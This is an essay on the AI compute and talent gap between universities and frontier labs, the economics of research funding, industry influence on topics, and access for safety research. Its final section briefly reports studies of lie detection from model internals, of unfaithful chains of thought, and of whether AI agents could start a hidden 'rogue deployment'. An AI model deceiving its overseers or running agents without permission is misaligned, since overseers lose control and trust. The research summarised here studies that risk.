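Khandelwal and colleagues then tested how much an academic could do with such hardware. They took Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model originally trained on 64 GPUs for three days, timed a few training steps on different machines, and extrapolated to the full run. With default settings, they estimated that four A100s would need 41 days. Searching through combinations of known techniques for saving time and memory, including FlashAttention, cut the estimate to 18 days. That is 72 GPU-days, compared with 192 for the original run, and the better-equipped academics could manage it.

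Training on so few chips is practical only for fairly small models. The 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia would take 170 days on the same four chips. Ai2's training run for Olmo 3 would take about 39 years on four GPUs of the kind Ai2 used.

Averages also hide large differences between universities. One American professor in the survey taught at a college with no computing cluster, only a desktop with four gaming cards, while a respondent in Switzerland was expecting a national pool of 10,000 H100s. Allen and Taufer found a similar spread in spending among 146 leading American research universities. Median spending on computing research in fiscal year 2024 was $14.9 million, but only $6.1 million in states that NSF gives extra help in competing for grants. The gap between departments is also growing. In a separate survey of 57 departments, research spending at the 90th percentile rose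 from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the most recent year, while it hardly changed near the bottom.

### The cost of using the best models

Until recently, the divide was mainly about training models. Using them is now a large research expense too, because researchers hand work to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing code, running an experiment and fixing what goes wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an idea of the cost. In October 2026, the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

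Over 250 working days, this comes to $600,000 a year. If the average includes weekends and holidays, it comes to $876,000. In the early 2020s, NSF's main programmes for computing research capped a small project, the usual kind for one or two professors and their students, at $600,000 over up to three years. A professor who used AI as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher could therefore spend an entire grant in a year, with nothing left to pay students. Even at $600,000 each, the AI use of 25 such researchers costs about as much as the median university in Allen and Taufer's better-funded group spends on all its computing research.

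The comparison overstates OpenAI's own costs, since the company doesn't pay itself list prices, but outsiders without a discount do pay them. The October figure is also a snapshot of fast-changing usage, as the title of Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* indicates. Few researchers there can have used close to $600,000 worth of AI over the past year, and they may use much more over the next one.

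How much academics lose by not having frontier agents depends on how useful the agents are. OpenAI estimates that agents complete 46% of the tasks they are given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, and researchers interviewed for the same report complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". Still, people who use these tools every day seem to value them highly.

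The Rundown AI also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up, but it had no controlled experiment to confirm this. If METR is right, researchers who can't afford the agents will fall further behind each year, even in work that never required a large training run.

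AI companies do not sell access to some of their models. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from a model that it had not released. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the papers solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning and, for many of the results, formal proofs that a computer can check. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

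Mathematicians everywhere can use these results, so the public has gained something from a private model. But an academic, however well funded, would need OpenAI's permission to give the model a different problem or find out why it failed on most of the 4,000. Lack of money therefore explains only part of the gap in access, and shared public computers such as NAIRR's can reduce only that part.

### Where AI researchers work

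The best evidence on the movement of people comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which tracked 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades. Much of the earlier work relied on surveys or on the affiliations listed on papers, and those affiliations can't show where researchers work after they stop publishing. Akcigit and colleagues instead matched published researchers to confidential US Census Bureau data on jobs and earnings, so they could follow people who never published again. They found that the share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

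"AI researcher" and "industry" are both defined broadly here. An AI researcher is anyone who has written at least one paper and has published most often in AI or a neighbouring topic, such as mathematical optimisation. This includes someone who wrote one paper as a student and has worked as an engineer ever since. Industry means every employer except colleges, universities and business schools. It therefore includes hospitals, and researchers over 45 who left academia tended to go into health care.

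Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that the number of academic research faculty had stayed roughly flat since 2006, while hiring by companies had risen eightfold. Akcigit and colleagues count roughly 7,500 AI researchers in industry in the 2000s and 18,000 in the following decade. About 70% of people with a doctorate in AI now take jobs in private industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier. So most of the change seems to have come from companies hiring new people rather than from universities shrinking, and universities have had to train those people with about the same number of teachers.

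The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and into the early 2020s, and about 70% of those who left stayed in industry over the following five years. Many doctoral students are on a university payroll, so a student who publishes a paper, graduates and joins a company counts as leaving academia. The figures therefore don't show how many professors resigned.

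Akcigit and colleagues also found that researchers under 40 became more likely to join large, established companies after 2017. The annual rate rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate of moves to other employers stayed at 2.6%. They link the rise to Google's transformer paper, published in 2017, because large firms had the data and hardware to use it. Some of the rise may instead come from their definition of an established company, which requires at least 1,000 employees and at least 20 years of history. Google, founded in 1998, only met the age requirement in 2018. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to count.

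Immigrants accounted for much of the growth in industry's AI workforce. The share of industry's AI researchers born in the United States fell from 51% in the 2000s to 45% in the 2010s, while the share born in China rose from 15% to 19%. The median age of AI researchers fell from 39 to 37 in industry and stayed at 42 in academia. Women's share of AI researchers rose more in academia, from 16% in the early 2000s to 29% by about 2020, than in industry, where it rose from 19% to 23%.

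### The pay gap

Pay at the top of the field rose sharply in the 2010s, when companies began to compete for people who could train neural networks. The table shows annual earnings in 2015 dollars, using data from Akcigit and colleagues. The top 1% figures are earnings at the 99th percentile.

| Group | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, 2001 | $595,000 | $301,000 |
| Top 1%, 2021 | $1.94 million | $392,000 |
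| Average for men, 2011–2021 | $158,000 | $93,000 |
| Average for women, 2011–2021 | $113,000 | $77,000 |

In AI, the earnings gap at the top grew from about $294,000 to $1.5 million, an increase of about 400%. Among scientists in all fields, it grew by 75%. The true gap is probably larger, because the earnings data include shares and options only once an employee has received or exercised them, and leave out investment gains.

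No public university could match $1.94 million for more than a few people. The average gap is much smaller, about $65,000 for men and $36,000 for women, which a grant programme could cover. Even these numbers may overstate what a professor gives up, since the academic average includes doctoral students and part-time teachers. Including them also makes it hard to interpret the finding that average academic pay in AI fell by 22% in real terms between 2001 and 2021. Akcigit and colleagues think the field's rapid growth brought in more low-paid students and temporary staff.

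The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT and most of the frontier labs' hiring, so they don't measure how large the gap is today or how many professors have left since.

Some academics work for companies while keeping their university posts. The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, but didn't change among scientists overall. Akcigit and colleagues think these figures are too low because the records leave out most consulting income.

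### What researchers publish after they move

Where researchers work would matter less if they did the same open work in a company as in a university. To test whether they do, Akcigit and colleagues studied researchers who changed jobs between 2004 and 2018. They compared those who moved from a university to industry with those of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. This comparison removes any effect of changing jobs in itself, and the two groups had followed similar paths before they moved.

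Three years after moving to industry, the researchers were writing 65% fewer papers a year relative to the comparison group and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year. Their patents rose more than sixfold, though from a low base, since the chance of getting any patent in a year rose by only 6 percentage points. Their pay was 63% higher than it would have been after a move within academia.

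These results are strong evidence that moving to industry is associated with less open research. They are weaker evidence that companies stop people from publishing, because researchers who are tired of writing papers have a good reason to leave academia. Whatever the reason, the effect on people outside the company is much the same. Akcigit and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jurowetzki and colleagues, which found that scholars who move to industry produce less novel work.

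Companies' share of AI papers rose from 27% to 32% over the period, but their papers tend to be harder to build on. In a small sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, Besiroglu and colleagues found that about 81% of all-academic teams released their code. Using a statistical model, they estimated a rate of about 49% for all-company teams.

Students can also be worse off when professors leave for companies. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied American universities that lost AI professors to companies between 2004 and 2018. Students from those universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. Gofman and Jin think the most likely explanation is that the students had learned less about AI. This harms industry as well as universities, but a single company has little reason to consider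 that harm when it hires a professor.

### Does more compute lead to better research?

The evidence so far supports the claim that resources have concentrated, but academics with modest equipment don't necessarily do less valuable work. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) found only a weak connection between computing resources and scholarly impact. They collected 13,921 papers from three leading language technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. After testing the method on 400 hand-labelled papers, they used a language model to extract the type and number of GPUs each paper mentioned.

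GPU capability was far more concentrated among papers than citations or awards were. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, the best-equipped fifth had 84% to 90% of the total GPU capability each year, but only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. After adjusting for factors such as topic and year, a paper with ten times the capability ranked about 3.5 percentage points higher for citations. Including hardware in the analysis explained less than half a percentage point more of the variation in citations.

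The best-equipped teams still had a modest advantage. Of the papers in the best-equipped fifth, 14.5% were among the most cited tenth for their conference and year, compared with 9.1% of the others. The measure is also crude, because only 38.5% of the papers stated both the type and the number of GPUs, and Chen and colleagues could see what hardware a team had but not how long it ran. A team that paid to use a company's model over the internet might report no GPUs.

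The more serious problem is that Chen and colleagues compared only published studies, which leaves out papers that nobody was able to write. Most of the published studies used fairly ordinary equipment. The median paper in 2025 had the equivalent of about four A100s, matching the 2024 survey, and only about 12% of papers that gave a number reported nine GPUs or more. The study shows that good research is possible across this range, which should reassure a funder who can afford many small grants but no supercomputer, but it provides little evidence about experiments that need a thousand GPUs.

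### Falling prices and open models

The price of AI has also been falling quickly. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some falls are much faster than this average. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of doctoral-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual rate lower, at 5- to 10-fold a year for tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

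At these rates, a university that waited a year might pay between $46,000 and $120,000 for the $600,000 of AI that OpenAI's median researcher would use in a year. A well-funded professor could afford that. This assumes that long research tasks get cheaper as fast as benchmark questions do. That is uncertain, because Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that prices have fallen unequally across tasks.

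Academics who wait a year can therefore get much of what the frontier labs have now. For many projects, the delay does no harm. A historian transcribing an archive doesn't need the newest model, and neither does a computer scientist studying why a certain kind of model makes a certain mistake.

Cheaper AI does not close the gap, however, because companies spend their savings on using more of it. The monthly doubling at OpenAI is measured in dollars, so if prices fall, use grows even faster. Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues found that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. Researchers who want to study what the newest systems can do, or whether they are safe, can't wait for prices to fall.

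Open-weight models help in a similar way. Epoch AI estimates that frontier performance becomes available on a consumer GPU within a year. A doctoral student can experiment on such a model without paying for each query. For research on how language models work in general, open-weight models have probably done more to narrow the divide than any grant programme.

Academics have little control over the supply of open-weight models, though. Most of the strong ones come from companies, which release them when it suits their business and can stop at any time. BERT became the subject of so many academic papers because Google chose to release it.

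## What companies leave unstudied, and how their money shapes research

Google gave BERT away, but companies usually expect something back from their research. Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out the consequences for basic research in 1959. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, by fellow RAND economist Arrow (1962), extended the argument to invention in general.

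A firm will pay for research only up to the value it expects to keep. Research produces information, which is hard to keep. Using it tends to reveal it, staff take it with them to new jobs, and buyers who inspect it before paying already have it. Arrow gives the example of a metal that turns out to resist heat. No patent system could let the owner collect the discovery's full value, because that would mean charging everyone who uses the metal because it resists heat and any inventor who goes on to test similar metals.

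Suppose a project costs 10, the firm can keep 6 of the benefit, and other people gain 9. Society would be better off by 5, but the firm would lose 4, so it declines. More generally, if c is the cost, p the firm's benefit and s the spillover, the project is worth doing when p + s > c, but the firm does it only when p > c. The market-failure argument is about projects that meet the first condition but not the second. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) explains that there are so many of these projects because spillovers raise the return to society without raising the return to the firm.

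Firms are especially unlikely to fund basic research, because its main users are other researchers. It is also risky, and no insurer will cover a laboratory against failure, since the policy would weaken its incentive to succeed. Even when a firm does keep the benefit, Arrow sees a loss, because sharing existing knowledge with another user costs almost nothing, and charging for it or hiding it excludes people who could have used it.

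The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of US government support for computing, applies the same reasoning to technical standards. A shared standard benefits a whole industry, but any single firm may gain too little to justify designing one and giving it away. Public benchmarks are similar. ImageNet's annual contest gave every company a common test of image recognition, but it took a university team to run it.

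### When a subsidy adds nothing

Now suppose the firm can keep 12 instead of 6. It expects a profit of 2 and will do the project without help. A government subsidy of 5 would make the firm richer but add no research, which is called complete crowding out.

A funder usually can't tell which projects need the money. Suppose a government gives 5 each to ten projects that cost 10 each, and six of them would have gone ahead anyway. The grants produce four new projects, each of which leaves society better off by 5, for a gain of 20. The 30 given to the other six only moves money from taxpayers to firms, but taxes also discourage some work and investment. If that loss is 20% of the 50 raised, it comes to 10, and the programme is still worthwhile. If nine of the ten projects would have gone ahead anyway, the gain falls to 5, which is less than the loss of 10.

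Grants to universities carry less of this risk, since companies are unlikely to have been planning the same work. They can still crowd out private research indirectly. Trained researchers and GPUs are scarce in the short run, so some of any new grant money will raise salaries and GPU prices instead of paying for more research. But a grant that duplicates a company's project can do some good if the company would have kept the results secret and the university publishes them.

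The theory also allows for companies to spend too much on some research, and the National Research Council describes several ways this can happen. Launching a product six months before a rival may earn a firm a lot of money while doing little for the public. A slightly better product can take a competitor's customers while benefiting them only a little. And when the potential reward is large, too many firms may compete for it, because each ignores how its entry lowers the others' chances.

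All of this sounds much like the frontier labs, several of which spend billions of dollars training broadly similar models. The council still thought underinvestment was the larger problem across the economy, but it concluded that public funders should pay more attention to where their money goes. In AI, the most plausible version of the market-failure argument is about gaps in what companies study rather than how much they spend.

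### Why some companies do basic research

*R&D is a Huge Externality*, a forum post, asks why private spending on research and development in the United States, at $463 billion a year, is more than three times public spending when so much of the benefit goes to other people. The post considers whether government money tops up private spending to the ideal level, and concludes that the total is still too low.

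Large firms fund basic research partly because they keep more of the benefit. Google can use a better language model in search, translation, advertising and office software, whereas a translation start-up can use it only for translation. Nelson observed in 1959 that companies with many product lines were the most likely to fund basic research. Arrow adds that a large corporation with many small projects insures itself, though imperfectly.

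Size also has a drawback. Arrow concludes that a secure monopoly has less reason to innovate than an inventor who can license to a competitive industry, unless the monopoly can keep much more of the benefit. Suppose control of an invention would bring in 11 a year. A newcomer would gain all 11, but a monopolist already earning 8 from the old product would gain only 3. This weaker incentive matters little while the frontier labs compete as hard as they do now, but it could matter a lot if one of them pulled far ahead.

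Companies also do basic research for reasons that have little to do with selling the result. According to the National Research Council, it helps them follow developments in science, spot promising ideas and work out what their rivals are doing. It also helps them recruit, because many scientists want to publish. A 2024 Washington Post article, reprinted by ITPro Today, describes how Meta and Google used to run their AI laboratories rather like universities. The companies let scientists choose their own projects and judged them by their papers and breakthroughs.

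AT&T's Bell Labs is the classic case of a company doing basic research. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, recalls that William Shockley's team there built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not as they had predicted. Shockley realised that the physics was incomplete, and his work on the theory led to a Nobel Prize. But AT&T's near-monopoly on American telephone service at the time gave it unusual freedom to wait for results. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, a summary of an article by the economist Nathan Rosenberg, likewise treats basic research as a very long-term investment that suits firms able to plan far ahead.

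OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematical papers in October 2026 shows that a frontier lab can also do basic research on a large scale. Few of those results have an obvious customer, though they advertise the model that produced them. The National Research Council asks whether there will be enough basic research. Examples like this show only that companies do some, which economists do not deny.

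Free-market critics doubt that governments need to fund research. The Cato Institute (2020) traces American peacetime science funding to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's research programme in the Second World War and feared losing the scientists he had recruited. Bush may well have had a bureaucrat's motives, but that doesn't make his argument for public funding wrong. Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* lists major inventions by people outside large industrial laboratories, such as the jet engine and the gyrocompass. It also includes penicillin and the cyclotron, which came from universities, so the list is stronger evidence against big organisations than against academic research.

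Another critic, Terence Kealey, points out that technology often comes before the science that explains it, as computers came before computer science. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, accepts this but replies that university research in such fields still feeds back into industry. Nelson's later essay supports this reply with two surveys in which industrial research managers, asked which academic fields had helped them most, mainly named fields with practical aims. Computer science is such a field, which strengthens the case for funding it but also gives companies more reason than usual to fund some of it themselves.

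In his essay, Nelson also criticises the market-failure argument, including his own early version, for treating universities as little more than a way to make up for what firms do badly. Universities have strengths of their own. For example, as he had already noticed in 1959, they are more used than companies to making their findings fully public.

### What the labs have stopped publishing

In AI, this difference was fairly small for much of the 2010s. Google published the transformer in enough detail for others to build one, and OpenAI later built its business on it. The labs have become more secretive since 2023. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March of that year, left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety.

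The same year, Google began sharing research papers only after it had turned the work into products, according to the Washington Post article. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Meta moved its research laboratory closer to its product teams, which Mark Zuckerberg said would bring "some level of alignment". A Google spokesperson told the Post in 2024 that the company still routinely published its research. That is true, but Google could publish many papers and still hold back the most valuable ones.

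These policies can't explain the sharp drop in publishing that Akcigit and colleagues found among researchers who moved to industry, because the moves they studied happened before 2019. Commercial work probably reduces publication even where no rule forbids it.

Secrecy has limits, because a product can reveal that a method exists. According to the National Research Council, knowing that something is possible is an important step towards discovering how to do it. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept most of the method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable model. Abandoned experiments are easier to hide because no product reveals them, so rivals and academics may waste money repeating them.

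Arrow explains why this matters most for new lines of research. At the start nobody knows which approach will work, so it makes sense to try many and drop the weaker ones as evidence comes in. That requires researchers to share results freely between projects, including those in different companies. Some secrecy may still serve the public, for instance when a paper would help people misuse a model, but outsiders often can't tell whether a lab withheld something for that reason or to protect its lead.

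### Has industry narrowed the field?

If companies pursue similar prizes, their research should cover fewer topics than academic research does. Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos tested this in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), using AI papers from a large public archive of preprints (papers posted before formal publication). They used software to sort the abstracts by topic, then compared the range of topics in papers with and without company authors.

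Counting topics would not be enough, because a field might have dozens of topics that are nearly identical, or put almost all its effort into one. One of the measures they used, the Rao–Stirling index, allows for both problems:

D = Σ d_ij p_i p_j

Here p_i and p_j are the shares of papers on topics i and j, d_ij is the distance between the topics (how different they are), and the sum covers every ordered pair of different topics. In a field with only two topics at a distance of 1, D is 0.5 if each has half the papers and 0.18 if one has 90%. If the split is even but the topics are so similar that the distance is only 0.2, D is 0.1.

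Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research had stopped growing in the years before 2020. Research involving companies was less diverse than academic research and more influential, as measured by citations. Company researchers specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. They did less work on other methods, the ethical and social effects of AI, and uses in areas such as health.

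This is the best direct evidence that companies leave some topics alone, and it fits the finding by Liang and colleagues that purely academic teams write more unconventional papers. But it shows only that companies and universities differ, not that companies made the whole field narrower. Academics might have moved to deep learning anyway because it worked. A narrow focus isn't always a mistake either, and concentrating on deep learning in 2020 would have been a very good choice.

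The study also predates ChatGPT and the public release of AlphaFold's predictions, a major contribution to biology by a company, and it couldn't include research that companies kept private. The labs may now work on a broader range of topics than they published on in 2020, or they may have converged even more closely on large language models.

Academic fashion can narrow a field even when funding plays no part. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, argues that reviewers at machine learning conferences treat scale and complexity as signs of depth. A large lab can assign one team to run huge experiments and another to prove theorems, while a small group with a simple, sharp idea may struggle to publish it. The paper includes no data on rejected papers. If the argument is right, extra grants would help less than expected unless reviewers also changed how they judge papers.

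### Choosing the topics

Funders can influence which questions researchers ask, what they report, and what they avoid saying for fear of losing a job. Critics of industry funding often treat these effects as one, although the evidence for them differs a great deal.

Companies' influence over research topics is the easiest to establish. They fund doctoral students, lend computing power, provide data and write papers with academics. According to a count cited in the Washington Post article, nearly 40% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 had at least one author employed by a technology company. David Harris, a former manager of responsible AI research at Meta, told the Post that corporate laboratories may not censor results but can influence which projects get done.

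In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla studied faculty at four leading North American universities. They found that more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The count depends on what professors disclose, and it makes little distinction between a small gift long ago and a large current grant. It shows that these ties are common, but not whether they change anyone's work.

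The Abdallas compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, which paid for academic research for decades while evidence of the harm from smoking mounted. They see companies in both industries using research funding to improve their public image, gain some say in universities' events and decisions, steer the questions that individual scientists ask, and find academics sympathetic to their views. The comparison is useful as a list of things to look for. But AI companies have many reasons to fund computer scientists, including their need for the results, and the tobacco industry's deceptions don't show that technology companies have done the same.

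Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who later became president of the messaging service Signal, argues in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that modern AI depends on data and computing infrastructure that a few companies control. Academics who want to work at the leading edge therefore need the companies' hardware and tools even if they never accept a grant. If this is right, the main source of influence won't appear in funding disclosures and would remain even if company grants were banned.

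*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* describes how credits for one company's cloud service could steer a university towards projects that suit that service, and make the results harder for others to reproduce. The company can also use its terms of use to define what research it permits. These effects are plausible, but the article is a review and does not measure how often they occur.

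Data can steer research in the same way. In the July Washington Post article *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, Tiku (2026) interviewed Pamela Mishkin, who had led OpenAI's economic research team for a time. Mishkin had pushed the company to share data on how people use ChatGPT. She later had to explain to policymakers that such data can't show whether an outsourced worker is about to lose a job to an AI agent. To learn that, a researcher would have to watch an employer reorganise its work. Economists who rely on the data that AI companies can easily provide may therefore learn a lot about chatbot use and much less about layoffs, without anyone intending it.

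### Changing the findings

A company that pays for research might also suppress or soften results it dislikes. The evidence for this is mostly testimony. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that he had received policy papers by former academics whose new employers in the technology industry had told them not to publish. Carson chairs a political campaign group that Anthropic and employees of other leading AI firms support, so he isn't simply an opponent of the industry. But he would not name the companies, and nobody can check his account without the papers.

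Tiku also mentions social media employees who alleged, or leaked evidence, that their companies had kept research on user harm private. These cases are weak evidence about academics with industry funding because they involve companies' own staff, whereas a professor with a company grant usually keeps the right to publish.

The companies say they publish unwelcome findings too. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's internal think tank, said in May 2026 that its research produces better data for the world even when the results reflect badly on AI. In July, Google released a report finding that AI was helping workers rather than replacing them. The report may be correct, but readers can't tell from a favourable result whether Google would have released an unfavourable one.

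Medical researchers can check for funding bias better, by comparing large numbers of company-funded and independent studies of similar treatments. Andreas Lundh and colleagues did this in a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They found that studies funded by a drug's or device's manufacturer reached favourable conclusions more often than others. Such a comparison is harder in AI because company and university teams seldom ask the same question with the same data. Until someone manages it, the medical evidence is a reason to suspect bias in AI research, but it can't show whether that bias exists or how large it is.

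### Hoping for a job

Researchers may also censor themselves even when they take no company money. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at Harvard, told the Washington Post that most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of "a future in which they work for Anthropic". He thought that just knowing the companies were hiring could limit what people studied and which policies they recommended. In May 2026 Casper had announced that he would never work for a large technology company. A friend working for Congress had told him that lawmakers prefer experts with some link to the industry.

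Researchers certainly have an incentive to self-censor, because companies hire many new AI PhDs and pay them well. Mohamed Abdalla told the Post in 2024 that it had been "a running joke" that the companies were hiring everyone, and that they funded the people who stayed behind. But Casper's remark is one person's impression of colleagues' private thoughts. Self-censorship is hard to prove or rule out because it leaves no blocked paper or cancelled grant as evidence.

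The hope of a job at an AI company could make people either less or more willing to criticize it. A student who wants to join a product team may avoid attacking the product, while one who wants to join a team that looks for flaws in models has good reason to publish a striking flaw. Job prospects could discourage criticism most in policy advice, since few recruiters would favor a candidate who had recommended regulating or breaking up the companies.

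Researchers may also stop speaking publicly once a company hires them. Between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three prominent economists who study AI and jobs. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's effect on workers, expected them to push for more data but said it would be a loss if they could no longer speak freely. All three were on leave from their universities and could return.

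### Governments steer research too

Governments have preferences too. Whittaker compares the tech industry's influence to the US military's dominance of scientific research during the Cold War. Under the Strategic Computing program, for example, computer scientists worked on the military's goals.

Political conditions on funding can change faster than military ones. In April 2025, NSF announced that it had ended grants that no longer matched its priorities, including some on diversity and on misinformation. A researcher who used NSF grants instead of company money to study AI-generated misinformation could have lost that funding after a change of government. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* defines academic authority as the capacity to judge knowledge independently of political as well as commercial power.

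Public funders can also be too cautious. Arrow reports an argument by Charles Hitch, another RAND economist, that governments are biased against risky research and centralise decisions too much. In a comment published with Arrow's paper, Hitch described how the US military bought aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes at their own expense, and the Army tested them against each other. By the early 1960s, the Air Force was choosing aircraft based on drawings and estimates. Companies had a strong incentive to exaggerate, and the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic bid. Grant proposals may give academics a similar incentive.

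How much a government steers the research it funds depends heavily on the terms of its grants. The Air Force left Barto and Sutton free to reject parts of the theory it had paid them to examine. Companies can offer similar freedom, but a government has an advantage in funding research on AI companies because it doesn't usually sell the product. It loses some of that advantage when its economic policy depends on the companies' success.

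Having several funders makes sense because every funder has biases. A researcher who can get money elsewhere can risk displeasing a funder, and a ministry or foundation may support topics that don't interest companies. Arrow suggested in 1962 that research institutes financed by industry, government and private philanthropy could play a larger role. Casper has reached a similar compromise. He told the Post that he would accept money from Anthropic or another AI lab if it came through a third party, and mentioned the recent uncertainty about federal science funding.

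## Safety research when a few companies hold the models

A grant that reached Casper through a third party would weaken a company's influence over what he studies, but it wouldn't give him access to the internals of the company's models. Safety researchers try to stop AI systems from causing harm through misuse, mistakes, or misalignment, which means pursuing something other than what their developers and users want. How badly the concentration of models in a few companies hurts this research depends on the question being studied, because some work needs only a paid account, while some needs records that companies rarely show to anyone.

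### What different questions require

Anyone with an account can study how often a product gives false answers. In 2024 Faiz Surani, Daniel Ho and others at Stanford reported that AI tools for legal research made things up in at least one in six test queries. But sellers can refuse access, as one legal publisher at first did when the group asked to use its main tool.

Other questions, such as whether a model's internal activity looks different when its answer is a lie, require access to the model's weights. In 2025 the evaluation group Apollo Research trained a simple detector on the internal activity of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta. The detector caught at least 95% of the deceptive answers in the group's tests while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. A university lab with a few good GPUs could repeat this experiment, but it would need the owners' help to try the detector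 on the strongest closed models, where a method that works on Llama might fail.

Questions about training are harder for outsiders to answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of trouble. If the developer rewarded the model for reasoning that reads well, the text may not accurately show how the model reached its answer. To rule this out, a researcher must know what the developer rewarded. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked into this at the leading companies in early 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026) lists the companies' own statements as part of the evidence. Academics can examine training directly only in fully open models such as Olmo 3, or in small models they train themselves.

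Researchers need records of real conversations to learn whether heavy users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. In work on this question published in 2025, OpenAI used software to scan nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions for emotional cues, and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with about 1,000 people. The academics could take part because OpenAI wanted a partner. Others have to use collections such as WildChat, which contains a million ChatGPT conversations from people who gave researchers their logs in return for free access. These people may not be typical users.

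The last group of questions concerns models that companies use internally before releasing them, or never release. METR studied whether AI agents working inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some private information about how they used them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Very few other organisations get this kind of access. One is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

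A grant is enough for the legal study and for much of the work on open weights. For the other three kinds of question, researchers also need a company's permission. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* advises universities to stop competing at the frontier and instead act as evaluators and curators of knowledge. The advice is sensible on cost, but it assumes that universities can get access to the models they are supposed to evaluate.

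### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares the research that companies and universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It covers 9,439 generative AI papers with at least one author from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or from one of six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). It classes 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

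Most comparisons divided each paper among institutions by authorship. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half the paper and half its citations. Counted this way, the companies produced 1,527 papers on generative AI with 119,845 citations, an average of 78 per paper. The universities produced 3,578 papers with 78,858 citations, an average of 22. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

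The companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety, about 16% compared with 12% at the universities. So if concentration harms safety research, it isn't because the labs ignore the subject.

Company safety research concentrated on alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and on testing, mostly before release. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to sort the testing papers and estimated that only 15% to 35% dealt substantively with what happens after release. Research on ethics and bias drew most of its citations from university work.

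They then searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words connected with high-stakes areas of use. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The table shows paper counts adjusted for authorship.

| Area | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy (invented facts, coding errors) | 28 | 24 |
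| Influence on behaviour (persuasion, flattery, addiction) | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

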